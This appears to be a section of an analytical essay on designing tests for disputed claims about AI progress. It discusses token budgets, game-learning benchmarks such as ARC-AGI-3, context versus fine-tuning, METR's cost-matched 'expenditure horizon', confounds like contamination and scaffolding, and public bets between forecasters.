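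When models get feedback, the token budget strongly affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 and made the past year's trend about 60% steeper. If the same pattern appeared when models answered without feedback, the optimists' third premise, that stronger models benefit from extra tokens for longer, would be much better supported. If several generations of models levelled off at the same budget on questions in history or medicine, the premise would be wrong for that kind of work.

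### New environments and human learners

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which defy common sense. One of them rewards a player who takes a co-worker's lunch with progress towards a promotion, but gives nothing for hard work. Eleven models played each game five or ten times in a row. They could use memory of earlier attempts, but their parameters didn't change.

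| | Average of best scores | Average over all attempts | Points gained per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human result | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Average of the top five people | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |

The top human players still have the highest peak scores and improve fastest. Li and colleagues chose them by their best scores, so an ordinary person would presumably do worse. Averaged over all attempts, Opus 5.5 did better than the top human result. These results are closer to what optimists expect than to what sceptics expect, but the models repeated actions more often than people did and tended more to stop exploring once they had a strategy that partly worked. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests but didn't plan ahead, and a later guest had nowhere safe to stay.

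Whether a model matches human performance can depend on the human standard used. ARC-AGI-3 first compared models with the second-best person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, under that standard, a lucky early choice in at least one level could largely determine a player's score. ARC Prize now uses the median number of actions among people who completed each level, from a group of about 500 members of the public. Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels.

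A good test also measures learning separately from skilled play. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on that test's design, compares the fewest actions a newcomer needed with the fewest that someone who already knew the rules would need. The difference is the number of extra actions that exploring took. A system that succeeds with very little exploration has either learned quickly or seen something similar before.

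In *Reason to Play* (2026), people solved 76% of the game levels, while the Qwen3.5 models ranged from 50% at 9 billion parameters to 80% at 397 billion. The improvement with size is hard to explain if parameters only store facts, although the models may also differ in other ways.

### The same skill through context and through training

In a fair comparison, one copy of a model would read new material in its context while another copy trained on it. Researchers would test both copies immediately and again after weeks of other work. They would also test whether each copy could use the material in new ways and whether it had become worse at anything else.

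Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran the short version of this test, comparing how well Gemini 1.5 Flash used texts it was trained on with how well it used the same texts in its context. One set of texts described fictional celebrities, always giving the name before the description. After training on these texts, the model almost never picked the right name when given a description. With the texts in its context, it was right nearly every time. The model also did better with texts in context when it had to combine two statements about made-up creatures, though context hardly helped with categories about which it knew only one fact.

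Training worked as well as context, and in many cases better, when the model first read the texts in context, wrote down what it inferred from them, and then trained on both the texts and its inferences. So context and training may work best together, which fits the moderate version of the optimists' case.

The evidence on retention is mixed. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on new tasks lowered models' scores on general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. A method that supplied the new skill through context avoided much of this loss. But *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that changing only two training settings, how far each update moves the parameters and how many examples it uses, gave a similar gain on the new task with much less forgetting. Anyone who reports that training is destructive should therefore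 show that they tried gentler settings.

Models also forget when they learn in context. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) gave models several small prediction tasks in one context and found that the tasks interfered with one another. More examples reduced the interference but didn't remove it. *Cortex* (2026) tries to combine the advantages of context and parameter updates by moving what a model learned from context into its parameters, and it tests how much of the new and old abilities the model keeps.

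These experiments all use modest amounts of material. Sutton and Javed's objection is about months of experience, so researchers would have to run the comparison for months to test it. If the copy that relied on context still performed as well as the trained copy after that time, the objection would be much weaker.

### Open-ended work at equal cost

In this test, models and professionals would receive the same assignments, such as a research plan, a legal opinion or a building design, and the same budget. An editor would put all the work into one format, since style can reveal that a model wrote it. Experts would then grade the work without knowing who did it, and two experts would grade some pieces independently to show how closely they agree. The model's costs would have to include failed drafts and the work of choosing between drafts.

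Even with all this in place, the result could depend on the budget. METR describes ten ways to score a model against its spending, half of which use people as a standard. An invented example shows why the choice matters. Two models and a person get the following scores:

| Spending per task | Model A | Model B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| $100 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| $1,000 | 65 | 75 | 70 |
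| $10,000 | 70 | 90 | 100 |

Model A scores higher than Model B on a test with a fixed budget of $10 but lower on one with a budget of $1,000, because each tenfold increase in spending adds 5 points to Model A's score and 15 to Model B's. A researcher could instead fix the score and compare costs. A score of 55 costs $10 with Model A and about $46 with Model B. A score of 75 costs $1,000 with Model B and would cost $100,000 with Model A if its trend continued.

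METR's "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as a person with the same money. If scores change steadily between the table's rows, the horizon is about $630 for Model A and $2,150 for Model B. This is the most useful measure for the dispute because optimists expect the horizon to grow until models match or beat people at every budget and it is no longer defined, while sceptics expect it to stay finite.

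If a model beats a person at a cost of $1,000, running it ten times may not give ten times the benefit. METR compares the problem to picking apples. The model may quickly pick all the apples it can reach, so further runs find little, while a person with a ladder continues more slowly.

METR (2026) measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Based partly on interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. Agents spent more than $10,000, but their horizons were between zero and $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

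This fits the sceptics' prediction for mid-2026 models, but the newer models' progress fits the optimists' case. The human cost is very uncertain, and the speedrun isn't open-ended because a clock decides which method is faster. Work that needs an expert's judgement has an extra cost. Suppose a professional charges $500 for a report, a model's draft costs $5, and reviewing it costs $50. If the reviewer rejects 60% of drafts and has the professional redo them, the average cost is

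5 + 50 + 0.6 × 500 = $355

The saving is much smaller than the price of the draft suggests, and with a rejection rate above 89% there would be none.

### What could distort the results

The main obstacle to testing the effect of parameter count is that leading companies don't disclose the sizes of their models. They also change their methods between models. Open models don't fully solve this. For *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) needed a family of models with many sizes, many saved stages of training and a known amount of training text at each stage. They knew of only one, Pythia, whose largest model has 12 billion parameters.

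Test questions in the training text can inflate a model's results in any of the five experiments. METR couldn't find out whether OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models on the NanoGPT speedrun. The safest remedy is to write new questions after training ends, but researchers can use them only once, because later models may train on them.

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the choice of model. In the games designed by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had an average best score of 50.7 with one system for reusing experience and 74.5 with a general coding agent. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the best model and the ninth best. ARC Prize now reports results both with common software and with each developer's own, which would be sensible for the other experiments too.

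Small experiments need so little compute that researchers can control them properly, but their results may not apply to large models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning is often the reason. With models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they saw no scaling law after trying 4 combinations of training settings per size, but an accurate one after trying 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a badly tuned experiment can make a good method look useless or exaggerate the benefit of size.

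Even with good tuning, long-range predictions can be unreliable. Schaeffer and colleagues could reliably forecast a model's mathematics scores only from models trained with at least about a hundredth as much computation. By that standard, predicting the scores of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would require experiments with about 10²⁴, which few universities can afford. Both sides should be careful with evidence from tiny networks.

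### Bets and stated conditions

In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. The tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and models have since made great progress on both. But three others require a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage can't win without at least one of these, so the result may depend on how experts judge open-ended work. The bet also covers any kind of AI, so Marcus could lose to a system that combines a language model with the symbolic methods he favours.

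That same month, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. One such task is enough to show that this condition hasn't been met, but it is hard to show that it has been, because someone may later think of a new task.

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI models would need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. It gave up this narrower prediction after testing Astra, acknowledging that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

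The optimists' forecasts are harder to test soon. Amodei's ten-year forecast of a "country of geniuses" can't turn out wrong before 2036. The performance curves Brown proposed would give answers much sooner. A developer could use a model's results at 10,000 to 1 million tokens to predict its final-answer accuracy at 10 million, publish the prediction, and then run the test.
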